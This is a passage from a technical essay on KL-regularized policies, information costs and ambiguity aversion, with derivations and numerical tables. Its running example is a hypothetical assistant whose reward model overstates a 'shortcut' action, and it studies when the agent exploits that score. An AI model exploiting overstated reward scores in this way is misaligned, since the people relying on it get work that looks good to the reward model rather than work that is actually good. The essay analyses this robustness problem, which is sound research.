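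Engh's examples are markets such as health insurance, where a shopper has to filter out the common plans to find a rare one. It is less clear what filtering would mean for a fine-tuned language model, which generates completions directly instead of searching through the reference model's. Engh also notes that the filtering cost doesn't include the number of options discarded along the way, although discarding them is the most obvious effort in a search.

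The value of η can in principle be measured. Suppose a new option appears and leaves the relative shares of two existing options in the surroundings unchanged. By Engh's formula, the log odds between those two options in a given state then change by 1 − η times the change in the log of their average odds. With a fixed default, the odds in each state do not change.

### Recent estimates and extensions

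Choosing what to learn is usually a harder problem than choosing an action, so the regress that Ortega and colleagues describe arises again. Maćkowiak and colleagues respond that people behave as if they had solved the problem, because they face similar decisions repeatedly and learn what deserves attention. For example, a personnel manager who reads hundreds of CVs a day knows which lines matter. The reply is weaker for rare events, and they concede that a driver is unlikely to pick out the most useful information when the car in front spins out of control.

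Engh raises a different problem, about what mutual information measures. Suppose a shopper must choose between two insurance plans, labelled 1 and 2, but doesn't know which has high coverage. High coverage is best for a shopper at high risk, and low coverage for one at low risk. If each plan is equally likely to have high coverage, and the shopper is equally likely to be at high or low risk, a perfect choice has an information cost of λ·log 2 whether or not the shopper already knows their own risk. The standard cost depends on how much the final choice reveals about the whole situation, not on the work of learning each fact. That weakens the claim that λ is the unit cost of thinking, since finding out one's health risk could take considerable effort.

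Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2025), in *Modeling information acquisition via f-divergence and duality*, extend the two-step solution to a wider family of costs. For some of these costs, the default differs from the agent's average behaviour. Part of the motivation is experimental evidence that people depart from the standard model. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2017), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, list several such departures, including that people find some states harder to tell apart than others.

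Economists have also begun to estimate λ, the unit cost of information, outside the laboratory. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (Wang, 2026) shows how to recover λ from choice data without assuming a particular distribution of tastes. The method requires one observed characteristic that changes payoffs and another that changes only λ. Wang applies it to Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short tasks, using pay as the first characteristic and the job description as the second. The estimated λ is close to zero when a posting specifies both the task and the amount of work.

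At the estimated information prices, the average probability of taking a task is 2.62%. Wang's model predicts that it would rise to 8.90% if those prices were halved, and to 12.87% if workers had full information. The predicted wage elasticity falls from 0.287 at the estimated prices to 0.037 under full information.

Wang's procedure links λ to an observable circumstance, but it assumes that workers are rationally inattentive without testing this against ambiguity aversion. A vague description makes a job harder to evaluate and gives workers less reason to trust any estimate of how long it will take. An ambiguity-averse worker might avoid such a job even if reading and thinking took no effort, so higher take-up of clearly described jobs would fit either explanation.

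## Deriving the same policy from an imagined adversary

The ambiguity-aversion reading, like the information-cost reading, needs a derivation of the KL formula. Ortega and Lee provide one without assumptions about effort. They use convex duality, a standard optimization tool, to rewrite the penalty in J as the outcome of a game.

### The penalty as damage

In the game, the agent commits to a policy p. An adversary then subtracts an amount C(a) from the score of each action, and pays

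λ·(E_p0[exp(C/λ)] − 1)

for the privilege. Because the payment is exponential, large subtractions are very expensive, especially on actions that are common under the default. The adversary may also choose a negative C(a), which raises the action's score and reduces the payment by up to λ·p0(a).

The adversary's net damage is the expected reward it removes minus what it pays. The largest net damage it can do is exactly the KL penalty:

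λ·KL(p, p0) = max over C of { Σ p(a)·C(a) − λ·(E_p0[exp(C/λ)] − 1) }

To prove this, note that each C(a) appears only in its own term, p(a)·C(a) − λ·p0(a)·exp(C(a)/λ), so the adversary can choose the amounts one at a time. The slope of that term is p(a) − p0(a)·exp(C(a)/λ). It falls as C(a) rises, so the maximum lies where the slope is zero:

C*(a) = λ·log[p(a)/p0(a)]

With these amounts the agent loses Σ p(a)·C*(a), which is λ·KL(p, p0). The payment is zero, because the average of exp(C*/λ) under the default is Σ p0(a)·p(a)/p0(a) = 1. (If p(a) = 0, the adversary does best by lowering C(a) without limit, and the equation holds in the limit.) It follows that

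J(p) = min over C of { Σ p(a)·[U(a) − C(a)] + λ·(E_p0[exp(C/λ)] − 1) }

and the policy that maximizes J is also the agent's best policy in the game.

The adversary's payment is the convex conjugate of the KL penalty. The conjugate of a function f is

f*(C) = sup over p of { Σ p(a)·C(a) − f(p) }

which is the distance one must lower a plane with slopes C(a) so that it nowhere rises above f. For a continuous convex function, taking the conjugate twice gives back the original. To apply this here, write the penalty as λ·Σ [p(a)·log(p(a)/p0(a)) − p(a) + p0(a)], which equals λ·KL(p, p0) whenever p adds up to one, and let p range over all non-negative numbers. The maximizing p is p0·exp(C/λ), and substituting it gives the payment above. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, obtain the same expression at λ = 1 for problems with many states, where the state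 with the largest average determines the payment.

Ortega and Lee leave out the factor λ in front of the exponential. This adds the same constant, λ·log λ, to every C*(a), so it does not affect the agent's choice.

### Why the adversary levels the payoffs

For the best policy, log[p(a)/p0(a)] equals U(a)/λ − log Z, so C*(a) = U(a) − F. Every action therefore has the same net payoff, U(a) − C*(a) = F. For the assistant that can ask, act or take a shortcut, with λ = 1, the amounts are as follows.

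| Action | Score U | Amount subtracted C* | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| ask | 0 | −0.297 | 0.297 |
| act | 1 | 0.703 | 0.297 |
| shortcut | 3 | 2.703 | 0.297 |

The adversary takes most of the shortcut's advantage away and makes asking slightly more attractive than it was.

The reason is easiest to see if the adversary moves first, which does not change the value of the game because the payoff is linear in p and convex in C. If the adversary left one action with a lower net payoff than the best one, it would be incurring a penalty for lowering the score of an action the agent would avoid anyway. It could reduce that penalty by restoring some of the action's score, so it makes all the net payoffs equal.

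Once the payoffs are level, every policy earns 0.297, but the KL-regularized policy is the only one against which levelling the payoffs is the adversary's best reply. If the agent always takes the shortcut, for instance, the adversary can subtract 4.605 from the shortcut's payoff and offset this by raising the other two, which leaves the agent with −1.605. Randomizing protects the agent because the adversary has to choose its changes before it sees which action the agent takes.

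### What the proofs cover

Ortega and Lee's theorem is about a single choice from a finite list. They treat a problem with several steps as one choice among complete plans. This is valid, but it doesn't show what happens at each step.

Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, start from choice data instead. In their model, an agent that picks option a receives u(a) + ε(a), where the agent knows u(a) but not ε(a). A malevolent Nature picks the ε(a) to minimize the agent's expected utility plus a cost Σ φ(ε(a)), with φ convex. Their Proposition 7 shows that a set of choice probabilities fits this model exactly when it also fits an agent that maximizes

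Σ [u(a)·p(a) − c(p(a))]

for some convex function c. Each of c and φ determines the other through conjugacy. Softmax corresponds to φ(ε) = λ·exp(−ε/λ), and Nature's best choice is then ε(a) = −λ·log p(a).

This result holds for choices from many different menus, provided that u and c stay the same throughout. The model has no default policy, but u(a) can absorb the term λ·log p0(a). An observer who adds and removes options therefore cannot distinguish an agent that incurs a cost c from one that fears Nature, as long as λ and the relative default weights stay fixed. Fudenberg and colleagues add that such data do not even show whether the agent would prefer a larger menu or a smaller one.

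In the softmax case, Nature's choice of ε(a) is never negative, because p(a) is at most 1. Each ε(a) is therefore a bonus, and it is smallest for the options the agent picks most often. Fudenberg and colleagues accordingly suggest a second interpretation, in which the agent wants to avoid regretting the options it passed over. The mathematics is the same as when the agent fears that a score is overstated.

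Brekelmans and colleagues extend the equivalence to sequences of decisions with any default policy, and to a family of penalties that includes KL. They also give the adversary's best reply to any policy, and show that the resulting payoffs are equal across actions only if the policy is the best one. In a sequence, C*(a) equals the action's advantage, which is its expected long-run return minus the policy's overall value at that point. In one demonstration, an agent in a grid world earns 5 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for stepping in water. On the square beside the goal, the adversary reduces the reward for stepping onto the goal and increases the reward for stepping towards the water.

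All of these results hold λ and p0 fixed, and they are silent on what would make either parameter change.

### One policy, several sets of errors

The duality also yields Brekelmans and colleagues' guarantee that the KL-regularized policy earns at least J(p) for every error C whose average of exp(C/λ) under the default is at most 1. The policy alone does not determine which errors it protects against, because that also depends on how the penalty is written.

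Many reinforcement-learning systems reward entropy, −Σ p(a)·log p(a), instead of penalizing KL from a uniform default. For n actions the two objectives differ only by the constant λ·log n, so they give the same policy. But without the default, the condition on errors becomes Σ exp(C(a)/λ) ≤ 1, which only errors that understate every reward can satisfy. This excludes even the original scores, where C = 0 for every action. If the assistant's default were uniform, the entropy version would "guarantee" a reward of 3.17, although the highest score available is 3. The KL version would guarantee 2.07.

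*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) uses the entropy version. According to Brekelmans and colleagues, this led Eysenbach and Levine to suggest that stronger regularization might make a policy less robust. Putting the default back into the condition reverses that conclusion.

*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) constructs another set, which limits the error on each action separately. The limit depends on the policy. The KL counterpart of this set allows each score to overstate its reward by at most λ·log[p(a)/p0(a)]. For the assistant's policy, the score for "ask" must then understate its reward by at least 0.297, so the set again excludes the case in which the scores are right. The worst case and the best policy are the same as before.

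That construction works well as a computational device but is an awkward model of ambiguity, because what an agent doesn't know about its rewards should not depend on what it decides to do. The set that Brekelmans and colleagues describe is the better candidate because it depends only on λ and p0.

### When the errors are large

The formula for J as a minimum holds for every C, including errors outside the set. Rearranging it gives

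true expected reward ≥ J(p) − λ·(E_p0[exp(C/λ)] − 1)

A tighter version follows from the fact that adding a constant to every reward changes every policy's reward equally. Shifting an error until it just fits inside the set, and then undoing the shift, gives

true expected reward ≥ J(p) − λ·log E_p0[exp(C/λ)]

*Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) describes sets of plausible rewards in this logarithmic form. The table shows both bounds applied to the assistant when only the shortcut's score is wrong.

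| Shortcut overstated by | First bound | Logarithmic bound | KL-regularized policy earns | Default policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.297 | 0.297 | 0.630 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.106 | 0.122 | 0.182 | 0.090 |
| 10 | −220 | −5.10 | −0.863 | 0.020 |

For an error of 3, both bounds are reasonably close to what the policy earns. For an error of 10, the shortcut is worth −7, so no policy could earn less than that, and the first bound of −220 is true but useless. The logarithmic bound improves on −7 by only 1.9, and this improvement never grows, however bad the shortcut is.

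The policy itself also does badly. It depends only on the score, so it takes the shortcut with probability 0.149 whether the true reward is 3 or −7. Once the score overstates the shortcut's reward by more than about 3.7, the assistant would have done better by following the default. Raising λ brings the probability closer to the default's 0.01 but never down to it, so for a sufficiently large error the default beats the KL-regularized policy at every λ. The KL penalty therefore offers very little protection against a rare action with a catastrophic hidden flaw, beyond the default's already low probability of taking it.

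Liu and colleagues criticize such sets for a different reason, which is that many of the rewards in them differ without affecting which policy is better. The error of 3 on the shortcut lies outside the assistant's set, but it moves inside if all three scores also understate their rewards by 0.175, a uniform shift that leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Sequential problems allow many more such changes, because one can add a bonus for entering a state and subtract it on leaving. An adversary that learns by trial and error may waste effort moving among equivalent rewards. Liu and colleagues keep one reward from each group of equivalent rewards, prove that this leaves the worst-case value unchanged, and report higher returns than other robust methods on their benchmarks.

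### An adversary who changes beliefs

Economists who write about ambiguity aversion and KL divergence usually imagine a different adversary, one that changes the probabilities of the states that determine the rewards rather than the rewards themselves. In *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004) describe a decision maker who has an approximate statistical model and fears that the data come from a distorted version of it. The KL divergence from the approximate model limits the distortions.

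The resulting criterion is known as multiplier preferences. Let q be the agent's best guess about the state s, and let U(s) be the utility of some action in that state. The agent values the action at

V = min over r of { Σ r(s)·U(s) + θ·KL(r, q) }

where r is the belief that Nature chooses and θ is the price it pays per nat for moving away from q. The minimum follows from the same algebra as the softmax formula. Let W = Σ q(s)·exp(−U(s)/θ), and let t(s) = q(s)·exp(−U(s)/θ)/W. The expression in braces then equals −θ·log W + θ·KL(r, t), which is smallest when r = t. So

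V = −θ·log E_q[exp(−U/θ)]

*Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2011) applies this to a version of Ellsberg's problem. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and θ = 1. A bet on the known urn is worth 0.5. For a bet on the unknown urn, Nature lowers the chance of winning from one half to 0.269, and adding the KL penalty of 0.111 makes the bet worth 0.380. The value is the same for either colour, so the agent is indifferent between the colours but prefers the known urn.

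The adversary gets weaker as θ grows, because a larger θ means more trust in the best guess, but stronger as λ grows. The two formulas also have opposite signs. To compare them directly, suppose someone draws an action from the assistant's default policy and hands over a reward equal to the action's score.

| Who can shift the probabilities | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Nature, at θ = 1 | −log E_p0[exp(−U)] | 0.069 |
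| Nobody | E_p0[U] | 0.120 |
| The agent, at λ = 1 | log E_p0[exp(U)] | 0.297 |

Multiplier preferences value the lottery below its average because Nature makes the good outcomes less likely, while F is above the average because the agent makes them more likely. Ortega and Lee note that a single formula covers all three cases. When λ is negative, F becomes the multiplier value with θ = −λ. They describe positive λ as cooperative and negative λ as adversarial.

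F can be optimistic about the default lottery and still be the agent's guaranteed reward against an adversary, because it is pessimistic about the scores of the policy the agent has chosen, not those of the default. In Ortega and Lee's game, the adversary reduces the expected score from 0.630 to 0.297. It cannot reduce it below 0.120, because the agent could keep its default policy, for which the KL penalty is zero.

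The two adversaries also lead to different behaviour. If an agent with multiplier preferences is certain of its scores, Nature has no beliefs to distort, and the agent always picks the highest-scoring action. If the scores are uncertain, it picks the action with the highest V, except where it can hedge by flipping a coin, so distrust of probabilities does not by itself produce softmax choice. Experiments in which people avoid Ellsberg's unknown urn therefore support an adversary who distorts beliefs, but that support doesn't automatically extend to one who lowers the scores of rare actions.

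Strzalecki also gives a stronger justification for using KL than Ortega and Lee do. He begins with a broad class of preferences in which Nature may face almost any convex cost. He then adds Savage's sure-thing principle, which requires that if two options have the same result in some event, changing that shared result should not change which option the agent prefers. If at least three events matter to the agent, the cost must then be a multiple of KL, even though the principle does not mention KL. Ortega and Lee start from the KL penalty and derive the exponential payment that the adversary must face, but they give no independent reason why it should face one. Their method works just as well for the quadratic penalty on risk in portfolio theory, and with no penalty it yields an adversary that cannot change anything.

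In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent (2023) separate two worries that the multiplier formula can express. An agent may not know which of several models to believe, or it may fear that all of them are wrong. They argue that Strzalecki's axioms capture the first worry, while the second originally motivated their criterion. The same distinction applies to reward models, since comparing several of them can reveal disagreements but not an error they all share.

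### Both signs in one objective

Hahami and colleagues bring the two adversaries' formulas together in language-model training. They replace each completion's single score with a probability distribution over its possible rewards R, and get two answers for what single number should represent that distribution in the KL-regularized objective.

In the pessimistic version, an adversary distorts the believed distribution of R, subject to a penalty of θ per nat of KL divergence from the original. The effective score is then the multiplier value, −θ·log E[exp(−R/θ)].

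The optimistic version comes from treating choice as probabilistic inference, with no adversary. This approach shifts the rewards so that the highest is zero, then imagines an event, "success", that has probability exp(R/λ). Averaging over R gives each action a success probability proportional to E[exp(R/λ)]. Applying Bayes' rule, with the default p0 as the prior, then gives a policy proportional to p0·E[exp(R/λ)]. This corresponds to an effective score of λ·log E[exp(R/λ)], which is never below the average reward. Conditioning on success makes an uncertain action look better because success is most likely when the reward happens to be high. In effect, the agent treats luck in the reward as something it can control, like its choice of action.

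For a Gaussian reward with variance σ², the effective score is the average minus σ²/(2θ) in the first case and the average plus σ²/(2λ) in the second. Suppose again that the shortcut's reward has an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, the other scores are certain, and λ = 1.

| Treatment of the uncertainty | Effective score | Probability of "shortcut" |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic, θ = 1 | 1 | 0.023 |
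| Pessimistic, θ = 4 | 2.5 | 0.096 |
| Use the average | 3 | 0.149 |
| Optimistic | 5 | 0.565 |

All four agents have the same default and λ, yet their probability of taking the shortcut ranges from 0.023 to 0.565. So a KL penalty towards the default is compatible with either attitude to uncertain rewards.

When θ is set equal to λ, as Hahami and colleagues do, raising the shared value keeps the policy closer to its default but shrinks the deduction for uncertainty. With a variance of 4, the deduction is 2 when both coefficients are 1 and only 0.5 when both are 4. A developer who raises the shared coefficient out of growing suspicion of the reward model would therefore make the agent less sensitive to the reward model's uncertainty. Someone who wants more of both kinds of caution has to raise λ and lower θ.

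The pessimistic formula also links several methods that developers use with groups of reward models. It approaches the group's average score as θ grows and its lowest score as θ approaches zero, and the Gaussian case matches the common practice of subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. That deduction can be too large. In one illustration, eight of ten reward models rate a completion highly and two flag it. At small θ, subtracting the variance term gives the completion an effective score below the lowest of the ten, which no weighted average of the models' scores could produce.

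In *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016) had earlier combined limited information processing and distrust of a model in one planning objective. Ordinary planning with a known model, Bayesian planning and worst-case planning are all limiting cases of this objective. Grau-Moya and colleagues describe model uncertainty as another information-processing constraint, so the mathematics of ambiguity aversion can also be described in terms of information costs.

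### Is there an adversary behind every policy?

Ortega and Lee concede that one can construct an objective for any policy. This weakens an account based on an imagined adversary, because the duality then supplies an adversary for each objective. Even McFadden's agent, which simply follows its noisy tastes, gets one. We also can't infer the adversary's strength from the choices. If the assistant's scores and λ were all five times as large, it would choose exactly as before, but its adversary would subtract five times as much.

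Eysenbach and Levine also prove that for any collection of reward functions, there is a single reward function whose entropy-regularized policy has the best worst-case performance across the collection. They start with a policy that already solves the worst-case problem and construct a reward function to fit it. They acknowledge that finding this "magical reward function" still requires solving the worst-case problem.

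Fudenberg and colleagues show how to make the account testable. Their model fits any choices if the cost c may depend on the option and the menu, but it rules out some patterns if c depends only on the probability. For example, if an assistant asks more often than it acts when the shortcut is available, removing the shortcut must not make it act more often than it asks. They state a general condition of this kind, called acyclicity, that can be checked against a finite set of data. But because their two models fit exactly the same choices, data that violated the condition would be evidence against both the cost model and the adversary model.

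The objection weakens the psychological explanation more than the guarantee. If a developer fixes the scores, the default and λ beforehand, the bound on the true reward is a theorem about the resulting policy, and it holds even if nobody was thinking about adversaries. That is a good reason to use the KL penalty when errors are likely to be moderate and to fall within the set. But the theorem would hold equally for an agent that chose by softmax because it ran short of time to think, so choosing by softmax is not evidence that an agent is averse to ambiguity.

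## What happens to caution when the stakes are raised

Raising the stakes changes an agent's scores, and what the agent does next depends on whether λ changes with them.

### Multiplying every reward by the same number

If we multiply every score by k and keep λ fixed, the objective becomes

Σ p(a)·k·U(a) − λ·KL(p, p0) = k·[Σ p(a)·U(a) − (λ/k)·KL(p, p0)]

The k outside the brackets does not affect which policy is best, so multiplying all rewards by k has the same effect as dividing λ by k. A chi-squared penalty with a fixed coefficient would also lose weight relative to the rewards, so this step does not depend on KL. The results below are for the assistant that can ask, act or take a shortcut, with λ = 1.

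| Stakes k | "ask" | "act" | "shortcut" | KL from default, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.823 | 0.136 | 0.041 | 0.040 |
| 1 | 0.669 | 0.182 | 0.149 | 0.333 |
| 1.5 | 0.408 | 0.183 | 0.409 | 1.323 |
| 2 | 0.161 | 0.119 | 0.720 | 2.838 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.968 | 4.346 |

The odds of the shortcut against asking are exp(3k)/90, so the shortcut becomes more likely than asking once k exceeds (log 90)/3, or about 1.5. Judged by either probability, the agent becomes less cautious as the stakes rise.

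Changing the unit of utility, unlike raising the stakes, rescales λ along with the scores and leaves behaviour the same. Strzalecki proves the corresponding result for multiplier preferences, where θ has to change along with the unit. Raising the stakes means adding utility while the unit stays fixed, which is hard to verify from outside. Ortega and colleagues derive a formula by which scores of −0.297, 1.703 and 5.703 with λ = 2 give the assistant the same choice probabilities as before and the same value F of 0.297. An observer who knew only the probabilities and F could not distinguish high stakes with a high information cost from low stakes with a low information cost.

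A reward model's scores have no natural unit, so developers can change the stakes without meaning to. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out that two reward models can rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different policies, because the policy also depends on the size of the score differences. They study correcting a reward model's biases, such as a preference for long answers, by subtracting the biased part of the score. The subtraction also changes the overall size of the scores. If it halves them, the policy responds as though λ had doubled, in addition to any effect of removing the bias. Lamparth and colleagues suggest rescaling the corrected scores to their original size to separate the two effects.

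*Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another accidental change to the stakes. If the training samples contain rewarded outputs α times as often as the model would produce them, the reward part of the learning signal is multiplied by α but the KL part is unchanged. Without a KL penalty, this would on average affect only the speed and stability of training. With a penalty and α above 1, the original objective peaked at around step 70 and then fell, while the distorted objective kept rising. If the assistant behaves as though the stakes had doubled when they have not, it scores −0.558 on the original objective J, compared with 0.297 for the best policy and 0.120 for the default.

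### A fixed price or a fixed budget

A KL budget works like Sims's fixed capacity, except that it limits the distance from a fixed default. With a budget of 0.333 nats, the assistant's best policy at k = 1 is the usual one, with probabilities 0.669, 0.182 and 0.149. Multiplying the rewards by k changes neither which policies fit the budget nor how they rank by expected score, so these probabilities stay the same at any stakes. Only the shadow price changes, from 1 to k.

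Grau-Moya and colleagues start with a fixed limit on how much information the agent can process, then rewrite it as a weighted penalty on information processing. They treat the penalty's weight as a measure of how limited the agent is. But if the agent really has a fixed limit, reusing that weight for a problem with different stakes gives the wrong policy.

Simple search procedures show the same contrast. The draw-and-accept procedure that Ortega and colleagues describe needs about 15 draws on average at λ = 1, and about 72 when the stakes double. An agent that takes the best of sixteen draws uses only the ranking of the actions, so raising the stakes doesn't change its choices.

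In language-model training, a fixed KL coefficient λ sets the penalty per unit of KL divergence, while a KL target like that of Ziegler's team roughly fixes the amount of divergence. A common practice called reward whitening falls between the two. It divides the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation, so the effective coefficient is λ times that standard deviation, as Lamparth and colleagues note. If all rewards double, so does the effective coefficient, and the policy stays the same.

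*Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) calculates how far standardized rewards move a model when each answer either passes or fails. To a first approximation, KL(p0, p), the reverse of the divergence used in the penalty, is 1/(2λ²) at the optimum, whatever the model's initial pass rate. With raw rewards of 0 and 1, the corresponding term is also multiplied by the pass rate and the failure rate, so the model moves less on very easy and very hard tasks.

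A fixed KL penalty on standardized rewards therefore acts approximately like a fixed limit on KL divergence, but only when λ is large. At λ = 2, the approximation gives 0.125 nats, while the exact figure is 0.120 for a pass rate of one half and 0.87 for a pass rate of 1%. The effective penalty can also change even when the stakes stay the same. The standard deviation of the assistant's scores is 0.41 under the default policy and 1.06 under the KL-regularized policy at λ = 1, so standardizing the rewards would increase the effective penalty as the assistant learned to use the shortcut.

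### What each reading implies about λ

On the information-cost reading, a literal price of computing should not rise with the stakes, because a second of processor time costs the same whether the decision is trivial or important. The agent therefore moves further from its default when more is at stake, which is sensible if a big decision is worth more thought.

When only one task becomes more valuable, an agent that divides a limited amount of time among many tasks behaves roughly as if each unit of time had a fixed value. If every task becomes more valuable in the same proportion, the agent has no reason to move time between them, and its choices stay the same.

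In the ambiguity-aversion explanation, λ limits how far the scores can overstate the rewards. Whether that limit should rise with the stakes depends on the source of the errors. Suppose the scores misjudge quality, and a client doubles the payment per unit of quality. Every error then doubles, so λ has to double to cover the same misjudgements. The policy stays the same, and the guaranteed reward doubles from 0.297 to 0.594. But if the possible error is a hidden repair bill of fixed size, a larger payment doesn't increase it, and λ can stay the same.

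Keeping λ fixed when errors are proportional to rewards can greatly reduce the expected true reward. The table shows this reward when the shortcut is actually worth nothing at any stakes and the other scores are correct.

| Stakes k | λ stays at 1 | λ rises with k | Default policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.238 | 0.364 | 0.180 |
| 3 | 0.065 | 0.545 | 0.270 |

When the stakes are tripled, the agent with a fixed λ takes the worthless shortcut 97% of the time and earns less than it would by following its default.

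Raising the stakes can therefore distinguish a fixed penalty rate from a fixed limit, but it can't show whether information costs or ambiguity aversion explains the agent's caution. If the agent becomes bolder, it may have a fixed cost per unit of information, or it may fear errors of a fixed size. If its behavior doesn't change, it may have a limited capacity to process information, or it may expect errors to grow with the rewards. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need separate evidence about the errors the agent expects.

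By convex duality, a hard KL budget also corresponds to an adversary, which does no damage to a policy within the budget and unlimited damage to any policy outside it. This is closer to a prohibition than to distrust of the scores, so proportional errors are a more natural counterpart to the budget in the ambiguity-aversion reading.

### When the adversary distorts beliefs

Higher stakes have the opposite effect on an agent with multiplier preferences. Consider a bet that pays 3 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1, and suppose that refusing it is worth 0. The agent's best guess is that these odds are correct, but Nature can distort them at a price of θ = 4 per nat. The value of the bet is

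−4·log[0.9·exp(−3/4) + 0.1·exp(5/4)] ≈ 1.02

so the agent accepts. If both outcomes double, the same formula gives about −1.40 and the agent refuses.

| Outcomes | Average | Nature's probability of the loss | Value at θ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or −5 | 2.2 | 0.451 | 1.02 |
| 6 or −10 | 4.4 | 0.858 | −1.40 |

The agent's decision switches at about 1.59 times the original stakes. If it could choose the size of the bet, it would choose about 0.84 times the original.

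In both models, a fixed penalty per nat matters less as the rewards grow. KL-regularized choice penalizes the agent for leaving its default, so the agent can move further from it when the stakes are higher. In multiplier preferences the penalty falls on Nature, and raising the stakes lets Nature move further from the agent's best guess.

Strzalecki notes that Hansen and Sargent also introduced constraint preferences, in which Nature may choose any belief within a fixed KL distance of the best guess. Economists use the multiplier version more because it is easier to work with. With a limit of 0.1 nats, Nature can raise the probability of the loss to 0.257. The original bet is then worth 0.95, and the doubled bet is worth exactly twice that. Whatever the size of the bet, the agent accepts it if the limit is below about 0.268 nats and refuses it if the limit is above that.

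### One agent with both coefficients

In the combined model of Grau-Moya and colleagues, each action first receives its multiplier value V(a), and the policy is then proportional to p0(a)·exp(V(a)/λ).

Suppose the shortcut is the bet above, while asking and acting still yield 0 and 1 for certain. The table compares how two agents with λ = 1 respond to higher stakes. One has θ = 4, and the other fully trusts the odds.

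| Stakes k | Distrustful: "ask" | Distrustful: "shortcut" | Trusting: "ask" | Trusting: "shortcut" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.768 | 0.024 | 0.729 | 0.073 |
| 2 | 0.574 | 0.0016 | 0.378 | 0.342 |
| 3 | 0.332 | 0.00001 | 0.089 | 0.731 |

As the stakes rise, the trusting agent asks less often and uses the shortcut more, so it becomes bolder by both measures. The distrustful agent also asks less often, but it moves that probability to "act", whose reward is certain, and almost stops using the shortcut. It therefore becomes less cautious if we measure caution by default behaviour, but more cautious if we measure it by use of the shortcut, a rare, high-scoring action.

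Each coefficient may or may not keep pace with the stakes, which gives four possible responses when k = 2.

| λ | θ | "ask" | "shortcut" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.574 | 0.0016 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.783 | 0.0043 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.548 | 0.047 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.768 | 0.024 |

Only doubling both coefficients restores the original behaviour. If λ alone doubles, the assistant asks slightly more often than it did before the stakes rose, because the shortcut is now less attractive. If θ alone doubles, the shortcut becomes about twice as likely as it was. Setting λ equal to θ, as Hahami and colleagues do, doesn't stop behaviour from changing with the stakes, since a fixed shared coefficient still matters less as the rewards grow. Dividing all possible rewards by a common measure of their size would stop it, because both coefficients would then in effect grow with the rewards.

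### Constant absolute and constant relative ambiguity aversion

Economists distinguish between adding utility to every outcome and multiplying every outcome's utility. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (2023) explains that under constant absolute ambiguity aversion, adding the same certain alternative to an uncertain option and a sure one never reverses the agent's preference between them. Fabbri, Principi and Stanca (2024) state the condition with mixtures in *Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Attitudes*. Let f be an uncertain option, let x, y and z be sure outcomes, and let αf + (1 − α)x mean receiving f with known probability α and x otherwise. If the agent prefers αf + (1 − α)x to αz + (1 − α)x, it must still prefer the mixture containing f when y replaces x in both.

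Constant relative ambiguity aversion uses the worst possible outcome, x*, in place of x. If the agent prefers αf + (1 − α)x* to αz + (1 − α)x*, it must have the same preference for any other weight α between 0 and 1. When x* has a utility of zero, changing the weight multiplies every utility by the same number. In terms of the value V that the agent assigns to an option, the two conditions are

- V(U + c) = V(U) + c (constant absolute);
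- V(kU) = k·V(U), with the worst outcome at zero (constant relative).

*Testing constant absolute and relative ambiguity aversion* (Baillon and Placido, 2019) illustrates both kinds of aversion with an urn of ten red balls and ten that are yellow or green in unknown proportion. Suppose someone values a bet on yellow as much as a known probability p of winning the same prize. If red also wins, the chance of winning rises by 1/2 whatever the proportion of yellow balls, and constant absolute aversion requires the equivalent probability to be p + 1/2. If the red balls are removed instead, the chance of drawing yellow doubles, and constant relative aversion requires the equivalent probability to be 2p.

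Two versions of the KL adversary differ on how raising the stakes affects the agent's caution. Suppose the prize is worth 4 units of utility, and the agent's best guess is that the unknown balls are equally likely to be all yellow or all green. The table gives the equivalent probabilities.

| Bet | Nature pays θ = 1 per nat | Nature has 0.082 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow wins | 0.142 | 0.150 |
| Yellow or red wins | 0.642 | 0.650 |
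| Yellow wins, red balls removed | 0.169 | 0.300 |

Both agents satisfy the absolute condition, but only the agent with a budget satisfies the relative one. For the other agent, doubling the chance of winning raises the equivalent probability by less than a fifth. Fabbri and colleagues show that this pattern, called increasing relative ambiguity aversion, holds for all variational preferences, the class in which Nature faces a fixed convex cost. An option's value is then a concave function of its utilities, so if the value is measured from zero, doubling the utilities can at most double it.

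The doubled bet fits these definitions even though it involves losses. We can start with the choice between the bet (3 or −5) and a sure 0, add 5 to every payoff, double the results, and then subtract 10. This gives a choice between the doubled bet (6 or −10) and a sure 0. Under constant absolute aversion, the adding and subtracting don't affect the agent's choice, so the change of mind must come from the doubling.

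Neither KL version allows ambiguity aversion to decrease, but participants in Baillon and Placido's experiment, as a group, showed decreasing aversion of both kinds. The experiment varied the chance of winning, not the size of the prize. For anyone who maximizes expected utility when the odds are known, doubling a known chance of winning doubles the expected gain in utility over not winning. Doubling a cash prize less than doubles that gain for a risk-averse person, so an experiment that doubles payments may raise the stakes by less than it appears to.

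## What happens to caution when the agent gains computing power

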